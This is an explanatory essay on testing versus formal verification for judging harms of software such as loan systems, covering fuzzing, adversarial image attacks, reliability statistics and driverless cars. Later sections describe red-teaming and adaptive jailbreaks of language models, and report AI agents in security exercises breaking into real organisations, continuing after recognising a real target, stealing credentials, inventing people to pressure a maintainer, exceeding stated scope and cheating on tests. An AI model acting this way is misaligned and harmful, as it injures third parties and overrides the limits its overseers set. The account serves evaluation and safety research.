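# Testing and formal verification as ways of assessing the harms of algorithmic systems

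## The dispute and the terms it is argued in

A bank that uses software to decide on loans enters facts about each applicant, such as income, debts, postcode and years in the present job, and the software returns an approval or a refusal. Many other institutions use software this way. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) lists programs that count votes, decide on welfare and financial aid, pick taxpayers for audit and air travellers for search, and grant or deny visas. Such software, together with the data, people and procedures around it, is called an algorithmic system.

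A loan system can hurt people through a coding mistake, such as one that makes it refuse everyone whose income ends in three zeros. It can also do exactly what the bank asked for and still cut a whole district off from credit, because the bank asked for the wrong thing. This report counts both as harms, or adverse effects, meaning bad outcomes for people that the system causes or contributes to, whether or not the software meets its requirements. Kroll and colleagues describe a serious case of the first kind, a medical radiation device that went into use based on its manufacturer's claims. A subtle bug let it give unsafe doses, resulting in six accidents and three deaths.

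The bank, a regulator or a court needs to establish whether the loan system does harm, preferably before it has turned down many real people. They can run the system and examine its outputs, or reason about it mathematically. The dispute is over whether running it can ever be enough to establish this.

### Testing, proof and what each needs

Heuristic testing looks for failures by running a system on inputs chosen by rules of thumb or feedback from earlier runs, without any guarantee of finding every failure. Each test needs a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output counts as a failure. Some oracles are easy to find. For example, if a tester submits the same application twice and changes only the applicant's sex, any difference between the two decisions is a failure. But no similar mechanical check can decide whether a refusal was unjust, so a person has to judge.

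Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification for every input the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, such as "Changing only the applicant's sex never changes the decision." "The system treats people fairly" is too vague to be a specification unless fair treatment is defined precisely. A single input that violates the specification, called a counterexample, is enough to refute the claim that the system meets it.

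Programs called verifiers do much of the proving, and two words describe how far to trust them. A sound verifier never declares a property proved when it is false. A complete one, given enough time, settles every case it accepts. The writer Hillel Wayne gives a small example of a verifier that errs on the side of caution. Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, takes a function that returns the item standing before a given item in a list, and which breaks when the given item comes first. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, flagged the bug without anyone having to think of that case. After the repair it raised a fresh alarm about reading from an empty list. The list could not be empty at that point, since the function had just found something in it, but the verifier could not work that out unaided. Wayne concludes that tests miss bugs and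 do not invent them, while provers do the reverse. (The half about tests assumes a correct oracle.)

The examiner's level of access also matters. An examiner with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access also sees the code, or the numerical weights if the system is a neural network. White-box access allows every test that black-box access does, and the examiner may also learn from the code which inputs are worth trying.

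### The needle in the haystack

The case against relying on tests runs as follows.

1. The input space, the set of all inputs the system could receive, is vast.
2. Any feasible number of tests reaches a tiny part of it.
3. A harmful case may lie in the part that nobody tested.
4. So tests cannot show that harm is absent.
5. A proof covers every input.
6. So testing cannot replace proof.

If the loan system reads 20 attributes and each can take 10 values, there are 10^20 possible applications. Testing them all at a million a second would take 10^14 seconds, or about 3 million years. Ten million tests would cover only one in ten trillion of the possible applications. A faster machine running a billion tests a second would cut the total time to about 3,000 years, but adding three more attributes would bring it back to 3 million.

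Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, did a sum of the same kind half a century ago. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, describes a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Is the circuit correct? The number of different multiplications is finite, 2^54, so the naive answer is to try them all. At some tens of microseconds each, that would take more than 10,000 years. (Hardware has since caught up with this particular example. At a billion multiplications a second it would take about seven months.)

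Most of the 10^20 possible loan applications describe nobody. If every person alive applied once, they would use fewer than one combination in ten billion, so one could object that the rest don't matter. Dijkstra pointed out that his multiplier would likewise perform almost none of its possible multiplications in its working life. He argued that we still want every one of them to be right, because we don't know in advance which few it will get. That argument seems good for a multiplier but somewhat weaker for a bank, which knows something about who is likely to apply.

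Dijkstra's famous remark that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...", follows as a corollary. In its original context, the remark applies to a mechanism treated as a black box, which an examiner can only sample and whose critical cases may go untested in whole classes. Dijkstra took this as a reason to look inside the box. *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, from July 1970, explains that the structure of a program may show that if certain cases work, all the others must work as well.

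Suppose the loan system's code checks only one yes-or-no condition per attribute, such as whether income exceeds 30,000. Then the 10^20 possible applications fall into 2^20 groups, roughly a million, and the program treats all applications in a group alike. One test per group covers the entire input space in about a second. Wayne lists this as one of the ways tests can show the absence of bugs, along with trying every input of a function that has only a few and restricting the claim to the inputs tested. So "never" is too strong, though it is right about most programs if one only samples inputs.

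Dijkstra worried that reasoning about most existing programs becomes unmanageable. He therefore wanted programmers to write only programs simple enough to reason about, and to build the proof alongside the code. He thought that doing this well could eventually eliminate the need for tests.

In *How Does Formal Verification Affect Software Testing?*, the computer scientist John Regehr writes that testing alone suffers from "needle-in-haystack problems", in which critical software almost certainly behaves in surprising ways that we need to know about, but we do not know how to make inputs that trigger them. His complaint differs slightly from Dijkstra's because it concerns the number of inputs less than the lack of any guide to the bad ones. Even so, Regehr calls it absurd to think we could do without testing.

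### The argument applied to public decisions

Dijkstra and Regehr wrote about software in general. Kroll and colleagues addressed lawyers and applied the argument to software used to make decisions about people. They argued against the common view that disclosing source code would make such systems accountable, and went through the available ways of examining a finished system to show where each fails.

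Static analysis, which studies code without running it, can establish useful facts, such as what data a program takes in and where it branches, but it can miss serious errors. The Heartbleed security flaw, a common type of programming error that put most internet users at risk, remained for two years in code that anyone could read, and the best commercial tools for finding that type of error did not find it. Static analysis alone also does not cover how a program interacts with its surroundings; some programs, for example, behave differently depending on the time of day. It is weakest on learned systems, whose decision rule is fitted to data rather than written by a programmer, because their source code shows the method of learning but not the rule itself.

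Dynamic testing runs the program. Kroll and colleagues repeat Dijkstra's point about it under the name of combinatorial explosion. They write that no matter how many inputs an observer tries, the observer cannot be certain what the program would do with an untried one. Their most telling example is the back door, a hidden modification that makes software misbehave on special inputs known only to an attacker. Random sampling has almost no chance of finding those inputs, and back doors have remained for years in commercial security products that experts had reviewed.

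Kroll and colleagues say much the same of structured audits. An audit is an examination of a system, often by outsiders, against legal, ethical or technical criteria. In a structured audit, the auditor feeds in related inputs and compares the outputs, as in the test that swaps the applicant's sex. This again covers only some inputs, and even an input that differs very slightly from a tested one may be treated differently. A black-box audit also gives little idea of why two outputs differ. The programmer may have written a special case, the two inputs may belong in different categories anyway, or the rule may be very sensitive to small changes. They cite an experiment in which changing a user's gender changed the online advertisements the user saw, including those for high-paying jobs. The experimenters could not identify the mechanism or say whether the result held beyond their data.

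Kroll and colleagues argue that assurance has to be part of the design, because an observer can never be certain that a system has a desired property unless its makers built it to guarantee that property. They want designers to choose invariants, which are facts about a program's behaviour that hold for every input, to write the software so that these can be proved, and to publish evidence that outsiders can check. They apply this approach to the lottery the United States uses to award some of its immigrant visas.

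"Never" is again a little strong. The claim relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for all programs but leaves open what an analyst can establish about a particular one. The article itself allows that verification sometimes works on code already written, and that an analyst who has shown by static analysis that a program behaves identically over a class of inputs can test one of them and infer the rest. It is still believable, as a practical claim, that software not designed to be verified will usually be hard to prove anything about.

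### Three questions in one argument

The numbered argument moves between three questions that have different answers.

The argument does not imply that tests fail to find harms. The advertising experiment found that gender made a difference, though it left some things unexplained. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents a tool called Themis, which takes a description of a system's valid inputs and generates tests that measure whether, and how much, the software discriminates. A few hundred well-chosen applications will probably reveal a harm that affects one applicant in fifty. The comparison to a needle in a haystack suits rare and hidden failures. It is least suited to the broad pattern of unequal treatment that people tend to have in mind when they worry about loan software.

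Tests can prove that harms are absent only if they cover every case, directly or through groups, but less complete testing can still provide evidence. In *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, Achim Brucker, who works on both methods, imagines two new planes, one formally verified that has never completed a test flight and one with more than 1,000 successful test flights, and asks which the reader would board. Most people would presumably choose the second. Its flights do not prove that it will never crash, but they are evidence of its safety, and the numbered argument does not account for evidence of this kind.

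The argument for verification is weakest when proof and testing are compared on the same system and the same harm, because "a proof covers every input" assumes that a proof exists and that it is about that harm. Regehr gives four conditions under which verification could replace testing: the verification tool must be trustworthy, the specification must be trustworthy, the specification must capture every property of interest, and all the unverified parts, such as the compiler and the operating system, must be trustworthy. His example is a robot whose software provably never injures a human being, but whose camera cannot reliably recognise human beings. He adds that we know extremely little about how to verify a specification that refers to things in the real world rather than inside the software. Most harms to loan applicants would need a specification of this kind.

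Specifications can also be wrong. The one Wayne wrote for the repaired list function was only a few lines long, but it was false for some lists, and he noticed only when he checked the article for errors. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that proving software matches its specification does not show that the specification is lawful, socially acceptable or good policy. They mainly set out to guarantee what they call procedural regularity, which means that a decision-maker applies one announced rule to every case. A bank could prove that it does this even if its rule is terrible.

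Some people objected that in real life nobody knows exactly what a program should do. Dijkstra replied that they were confusing "exact" with "complete", since some requirements can be precise before the full list is finished. This is a fair point in favour of proof. Nobody can list everything that would make a lending system harmful, but "sex alone never changes the decision" is exact, and for some systems a verifier could settle it for all 10^20 applications. That proof would not show whether the system turns down most applicants from a poor district because of their postcode. A tester might find that out in an afternoon by submitting a few hundred applications from the district.

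## How heuristic search finds failures and which ones it misses

Most practical testing makes some use of earlier results. A tester who suspects that the postcode matters might submit a few hundred of the 10^20 possible applications, all from one poor district, and send more like the early refusals if those look odd. The haystack argument rests on the assumption that every input is chosen at random, regardless of earlier results.

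The usual procedure is a loop in which the tester, or a program, generates an input, runs the system on it and applies the oracle to the output. If the output is a failure, the tester has a counterexample. If not, other information from the run, such as which parts of the code it reached or how close the output came to being a failure, helps guide the choice of the next input. Testing methods differ mainly in which information they use for this and in what oracle they have.

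### What guides the search

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the tester first adds counters to the program that record which branches of the code each run takes. The fuzzer starts with a few ordinary inputs, alters one at random and runs the program on it. If the altered input reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer saves it to alter again later. Otherwise it discards the input. The oracle usually detects only crashes, hangs or memory errors, so a fuzzer could find an application that crashes the bank's software but would miss one that the software wrongly refuses.

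Tracking which branches each input reaches can greatly shorten a search. Suppose the loan software crashes only when nine of the 20 attributes each take one particular value out of ten, which is true of one application in a billion. If the code checks the nine attributes one after another, each correct value opens a new branch. A random change to a random attribute has a 1 in 200 chance of supplying the next correct value (1 in 20 for the attribute, then 1 in 10 for the value). A fuzzer that always works from the input that has got furthest would need about 1,800 runs on average to find the crash, compared with a billion for blind guessing.

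Property-based testing allows a richer oracle. Koen Claessen and John Hughes made the method popular in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell. The tester writes a property that should hold for every input, such as "the bank never lends more than the applicant asked for", and a generator that produces random valid applications. The tool then checks the property on about a hundred of them. When one fails, the tool tries simpler versions of it and keeps any that still fail, until it has a counterexample small enough for a person to understand.

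Whoever writes the generator provides most of the guidance here. A generator that draws loan amounts evenly from £1 to £1 million will hardly ever try exactly £10,000, where a separate rule for large loans may begin. Experienced testers therefore make their generators produce zeros, limits and empty lists more often.

Often nobody can state what the right output is. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, avoids this difficulty by checking whether a change to the input has the expected effect on the output. The test that swaps the applicant's sex is a metamorphic test. Another would raise only the applicant's income and count a change from approval to refusal as a failure. The tester uses the chosen relation to make the second input from the first, which can come from a fuzzer or old records. Two wrong outputs can still satisfy the relation, so a system that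 refuses everybody passes both tests.

Neural networks offer a much more informative hint to anyone with white-box access. Take a network that labels photographs, and let L(x, y) be a number that grows as the network becomes less confident of the true label y for the image x. Calculus gives the gradient of L, which shows for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker would increase L. The attack known as projected gradient descent repeats one step:

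x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)) )

Here α is a small step size, and Π keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value, often 8 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. A few dozen steps are usually enough to make an undefended network mislabel an image that looks unchanged to a person, while random changes of the same size rarely cause an error.

This search finds only the kind of failure the tester specifies. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, criticizes many robustness methods for assuming narrow and artificial threats. For example, attacks on vision systems often stay within a mathematical limit on pixel changes, whereas real disturbances come from rain, fog or somebody altering the scene.

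Engineers who test vehicles and controllers in simulators can use a similar hint without seeing inside the software. Suppose the specification for a self-driving car is that it always stays at least two metres from a pedestrian. For each simulated drive, the testing program takes the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian and subtracts two metres. A score of 3 means the car met the specification easily, 0.2 means it barely did, and anything below zero is a counterexample. An optimiser then tries to lower the score by adjusting whatever the tester lets it control, such as when the pedestrian steps out and how wet the road is. Researchers call this falsification. A failure found in the simulator may not happen on a real road. *Science of Safe AI* lists poor relevance to real deployments among the weaknesses of testing and simulation, along with the lack of adequate ways to measure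 test coverage.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out what it can be made to do. With a language model, the attackers write prompts meant to get help that the model should refuse to give, and a person or another model judges whether the reply would help someone do harm. The attackers can use the model's replies as hints about what to try next. For example, a polite refusal that explains its reasons may show an attacker which reason to argue with. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety testing of the company's flagship model, reports two kinds of red-teaming. One uses a fixed set of hostile prompts that attacker models wrote in advance. In the other, attackers hold a conversation with the model and adjust their strategy as it answers.

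### Failures come in clusters

The best reply to the image of the needle is that real failures are rarely isolated. In *Testing v. informal reasoning*, Dan Luu argues that testing a system in one state can reveal something about its behaviour in another, unless you treat the system as an unknowable black box. He is disputing a claim in *Out of the Tar Pit*, a paper on software complexity, that you can learn nothing about other states from such a test. Luu cites John Regehr's experience with Csmith, a program that tests compilers. When Csmith finds one bug, reducing the failing input to a smaller one often turns up several more. The reduced inputs are all closely related to the original, so it seems that inputs similar to one that triggers a bug are a good place to look for others.

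This is because a coding mistake usually sits in code that many inputs pass through. The mistake that makes the loan system refuse everyone whose income ends in three zeros affects one whole-pound income in a thousand, however many applications are possible. Real applications would trigger it even sooner, since people like to give round figures.

Luu's other evidence comes from seven and a half years of designing and testing processors at a company that relied mainly on testing. Modern processors guess which instructions they will need next and keep copies of data in caches, and Luu thinks this makes them far too complicated for anyone to reason about informally. He recalls customers finding two bugs in that time. One was a manufacturing fault with no equivalent in software, and the other was a logic error in the cache. He concedes that testing may not find every bug, but argues that it can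 make a product more reliable than nearly any software company cares to make its own.

This is one engineer's memory of one company, but it is evidence against the idea that testing a huge input space is hopeless. It may not apply to lending, because Luu's count depends on customers noticing the bugs that testers missed. People who buy processors can often tell when one goes wrong. When a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, the letter looks like any other refusal, so a lender that received two complaints in seven and a half years could conclude much less from them.

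### A failure with nothing nearby

The crash that needs nine particular values would be harder to find if the code joined the attributes into a single nine-digit number and made one comparison, instead of checking them one after another. An application with eight of the nine values correct would then take exactly the same path as one with none correct. The fuzzer's counters would show nothing new and the output would look normal, so the search would have no gradient to follow and would become the blind draw from the haystack argument.

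Each random test has one chance in 10^9 of hitting the failing combination. The chance that a billion of them all miss is (1 − 10^−9)^(10^9), which is about 1/e, or 37%. So a billion random tests find the failure with probability 63%, and it takes about 4.6 billion to raise that to 99%. A tester who works through the combinations in order, without repeats, is certain to find the failure within a billion tests. Running a billion tests takes 17 minutes at a million tests a second, but 32 years if each test takes a second.

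Someone with the source code doesn't need to guess at all. A constraint solver is a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions. Given the comparison in the code, it reads off the nine values almost at once. *How Does Formal Verification Affect Software Testing?* mentions two tools, KLEE and SAGE, that use formal methods to produce test cases, and both of them use solvers in this way. The remedy has its own limit. If whoever planted the failure first scrambled the nine digits with a cryptographic function, which is easy to compute forwards and practically impossible to reverse, the solver would be stuck as well. (With only a billion combinations one could still try them all, but a trigger that used all 20 attributes would rule that out.)

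Accidental bugs are probably seldom confined to a few inputs, whereas back doors are, because an attacker who plants one doesn't want anyone else to trigger it by chance. A tester's success in finding accidental bugs is therefore weak evidence of whether the software contains a back door.

### When the hint is wrong

A search can also miss failures because it follows a misleading hint. The best-documented case concerns defences for image classifiers. After researchers showed that tiny changes to an image could fool a neural network, many others published defences and tested them with gradient-guided attacks. The attacks found few failures, so the defences seemed to work.

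In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine of these defences, all accepted at the same leading conference that year. Seven interfered with the gradient. Some put the image through a step with no useful slope, such as rounding each pixel to a coarse scale. Others added randomness, so the gradient pointed in a different direction on every run. The failures still existed, but the attack could no longer use the gradient to find them.

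The repairs were simple. For the steps without a slope, Athalye and his co-authors ran the real defence forwards but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. For the random defences, they averaged the gradient over many runs. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. The two defences that did not interfere with gradients both worked by training the network on attacked images, and the re-examination did not overturn the claims made for them.

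The paper also lists warning signs of a broken search, which are useful well beyond images. The guidance is faulty if random guessing finds failures that the guided attack misses. It is also faulty if an attack that may change the image without limit still fails sometimes, because such an attack could replace a cat with a dog. A tester can run these checks without knowing how the defence works.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein's AutoAttack (2020) is a standard set of four attacks that need no tuning by hand, one of which uses no gradients. When they ran it on more than 50 published models, all but one were less accurate under attack than their original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. A fixed set of attacks gives everyone the same minimum standard, which makes it harder to publish a weak test by accident, but an attack designed for a particular defence might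 still do better.

Seven years after the work on images, researchers were still testing defences for language models against attackers who did not know how the models were defended. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 recent defences against harmful prompts and against instructions hidden in documents. The original papers for most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. With attacks adapted to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

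Some developers now report tests that better address this problem. An attacker model that had no part in producing training data wrote half of OpenAI's fixed set of prompts, which helps check whether the tested model has merely learned to refuse attacks it has seen. OpenAI gives its conversational attackers n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measure becomes more demanding as n grows. On a separate test with hidden instructions, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. If attempts were independent, a model that reliable would resist all of a hundred attempts about 81% of the time and all of a thousand about 12% of the time. Real attackers also learn from earlier attempts, so the true figures could be lower.

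The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured models' safeguards by the effort needed to break them. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports its findings from December 2025. AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Effort seems a sensible thing to measure when the number of failures will never be zero. But it depends on the searchers as much as on the model, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

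### A test makes the system act

Unlike working through a proof, testing runs the system, which may cause harm during the test. Testers of loan software can easily prevent this by using invented applications or old records and not sending out the decisions. Harm is much harder to prevent when testing agents, which are language models that run programs, use the internet and work through long tasks alone.

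Companies often test an agent's computer security skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which it must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that three of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during such exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside firm that built the exercises.

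In one exercise the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the target was real but carried on. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a widely used public repository. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, where it stole credentials. A third model, built for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

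Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models followed the exercise's instructions while believing something false. That seems fair for most of the runs, but less so for those in which Opus 4.7 recognised the truth. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed were involved in the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the review missed a fourth incident because the company had relied on AI agents to find the relevant records, and they overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. That incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first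 scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

AISI had a similar accident, though it had allowed internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

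Part of the cause was a mistake in the test's instructions, which in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise by the intended route. But AISI points out that agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed.

### Safer tests and what they leave out

An obvious remedy is to simulate the internet as well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how AISI did this with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, in a test whose results it published in September 2026. The test concerned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people will install. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that would normally block such activity. Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol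 did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local machines were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked targets on the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first, and it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

The 29.2% figure comes from one kind of simulated exercise. It is not an estimate of how often Astra would do such things in ordinary use, where the classifiers are on and most tasks do not involve breaking into networks. Because the figure counts completed attacks, it reflects both a model's readiness to attack and its skill, so differences in skill may explain some of the gap between Astra and the older models.

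OpenAI's own tests ranked the same two models in the opposite order. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may well be right, because a model can behave better than its predecessor on everyday tasks and worse in situations that few of those tasks produce. A tester who looked only at the average would miss the worse behaviour.

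AISI concluded from its simulations that information about earlier incidents is a valuable guide to where such failures lie, which extends the clustering argument to agents. Anthropic also used an earlier incident, the attempted attack on the open-source project, and restarted the exercise from one point in the recorded transcript. This made a failure that had appeared in only a few of the original runs easy to reproduce. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83% of the replays. Three other models, tested under similar conditions, did so in 0 to 13%.

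Starting from known failures doesn't help find new kinds, and AISI calls the detection of novel failures an urgent and open technical question, Help Net Security reports. AISI also worried that a model may notice the simulation and behave differently, a problem that doesn't arise when testing a multiplier circuit. Agents can mistake a simulation for the real world, or the real world for a simulation. In Anthropic's incident with the booby-trapped package, Mythos 5 briefly considered that it might be on the real internet, in which case publishing would be wrong. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. More realistic tests give a model less reason to suspect a simulation, but the easiest way to make a test realistic is to connect it to the real world, which carries the risks that AISI and Anthropic discovered.

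The oracle is also a problem here, because a test that checks only whether the agent produced the hidden text can't distinguish a clever break-in from an unintended shortcut. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability.

AISI's hardest exercise so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with no deliberately planted way in. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A setup error had given both models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so the runs show what the models can do from inside a network but not whether they could have got in. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security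 Centre said that the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve Zero Energy in any attempt, but it would be risky to conclude that it cannot. Successful runs cost a median of $168 with one of the newer models and $429 with the other, so testers make a dozen attempts where a fuzzer would make a billion. AISI has also found that agents do better when testers raise the cap on computing.

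## What can be inferred when tests find nothing

Suppose the bank draws 3,000 applications at random from last year's files and runs them through its loan software. An experienced loan officer checks every decision and finds no wrongful refusals. This limits how often the software can refuse people wrongfully, but doesn't prove that it never does.

Let p be the probability that the software fails on a randomly chosen use. It passes one random test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance, solve

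(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 95% confidence, the bank's software therefore fails on at most 3/3,000, or one in a thousand, applications. (For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.) The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty such test runs would find no failures. Saying that the rate itself has a 95% chance of being below 3/n would also require a view of which rates were likely before the tests.

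This calculation does not depend on the size of the input space. Three thousand clean tests give the same bound whether there are a million possible applications or 10^20, which answers much of the haystack argument. The tests cover almost none of the possible applications, but they can still represent the ones people send in, provided the tester draws them at random from real use. Tests from a fuzzer or a red team don't count towards n, because fuzzers and red teams choose inputs to provoke failures.

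Showing that failures are very rare takes many tests. A bound of one in a million needs about 3 million tests without a failure, and if people use the system 100 million times a day, that bound still allows 100 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day takes 300 million tests without a failure, which is three days of traffic with a person or program checking every answer.

What clean tests show also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, treat a black-box audit as a statistical hypothesis test and compare its starting assumption to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that the bank complies, that presumption stands after ten clean tests, just as it would without any tests. If the auditor presumes that the software fails more than once in a thousand applications, the bank needs about 3,000 clean tests to overturn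 that presumption.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft has to fail less than once in a billion hours. Two papers from 1993 worked out what it would take to show this by testing.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 10^−9 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If failures come at a constant rate, the average time to a failure when testing one copy is 10^10 hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce the average wait to about 114 years, and a single failure is a poor basis for estimating the failure rate.

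Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a popular shortcut called a reliability growth model. The tester fixes each bug as it appears, plots how the failure rate falls, and extends the trend. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the flight requirement is a failure chance of 2.78 × 10^−15 per input. On this trend, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running the program. This estimate assumes that a line drawn through six points holds for another eleven orders of magnitude.

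Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the returns diminish because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining bugs rarely cause failures, so fixing each one improves reliability less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution.

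They then derive a more direct measure than the 95% bound, the probability that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion, this probability is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. An even chance of another billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours first.

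Other evidence helps less than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded on all of its n previous projects, the same kind of reasoning gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that it succeeds again. After ten successes, the chance of failure on the next project is still one in twelve. Programs written by separate teams to do the same job don't fail independently, because teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Strigini were also cautious about proofs, for much the same reasons as Regehr.

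This problem is less severe for the loan system, because the software can process old applications far faster than new ones arrive. At a million applications a second, 3 million tests take three seconds. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their estimate of a million years of testing falls to 1.32 years.

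But the loan officer then has 3 million decisions to check, which at ten minutes each would take 500,000 hours, or roughly 280 working years. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at the authors' earlier paper, makes the same point about software in general. Faster computers have made enormous test runs feasible, so the main doubt is now whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted. If the officer overlooks one wrongful refusal in ten, the bound only rises from 3/n to about 3.3/n, but the bound is worthless if the officer shares the prejudices built into the software.

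Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, though other writers often attribute one to them. The claims a tester can make depend on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argues similarly in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

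### Driverless cars

In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher. They would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 × 10^−8), which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of the report. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

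Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had since driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of September 2025. Injuries are common enough for a comparison with human driving at this scale, as Kalra and Paddock expected. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the first 56.7 million miles with human driving in the same cities and found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

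The mileage so far is too small to show whether Waymo cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Even with no deaths, 127 million miles would only show a rate below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human figure of 1.09. At least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved Waymo cars. In both cases another vehicle ran into the Waymo car, but the human figure includes every death regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to include these too. With two deaths the bound becomes 6.3/n, where n is the number of miles driven, or about 5 deaths per 100 million miles. Bringing it down to 1.09 would take around 578 million miles without a third death. So even if the growing fleet passed 275 million miles during 2026, which would have been enough with no deaths, the question would remain open.

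These calculations also assume that the fleet's software stays the same and that its roads are typical of the United States. But Waymo keeps revising its software and has operated mostly in cities with mild weather. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, so miles driven before an update are weaker evidence of how safe the cars are after it.

### Getting more out of the same tests

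Statisticians have several ways to reach a stronger conclusion from fewer tests. Each of them replaces some of the missing tests with an assumption.

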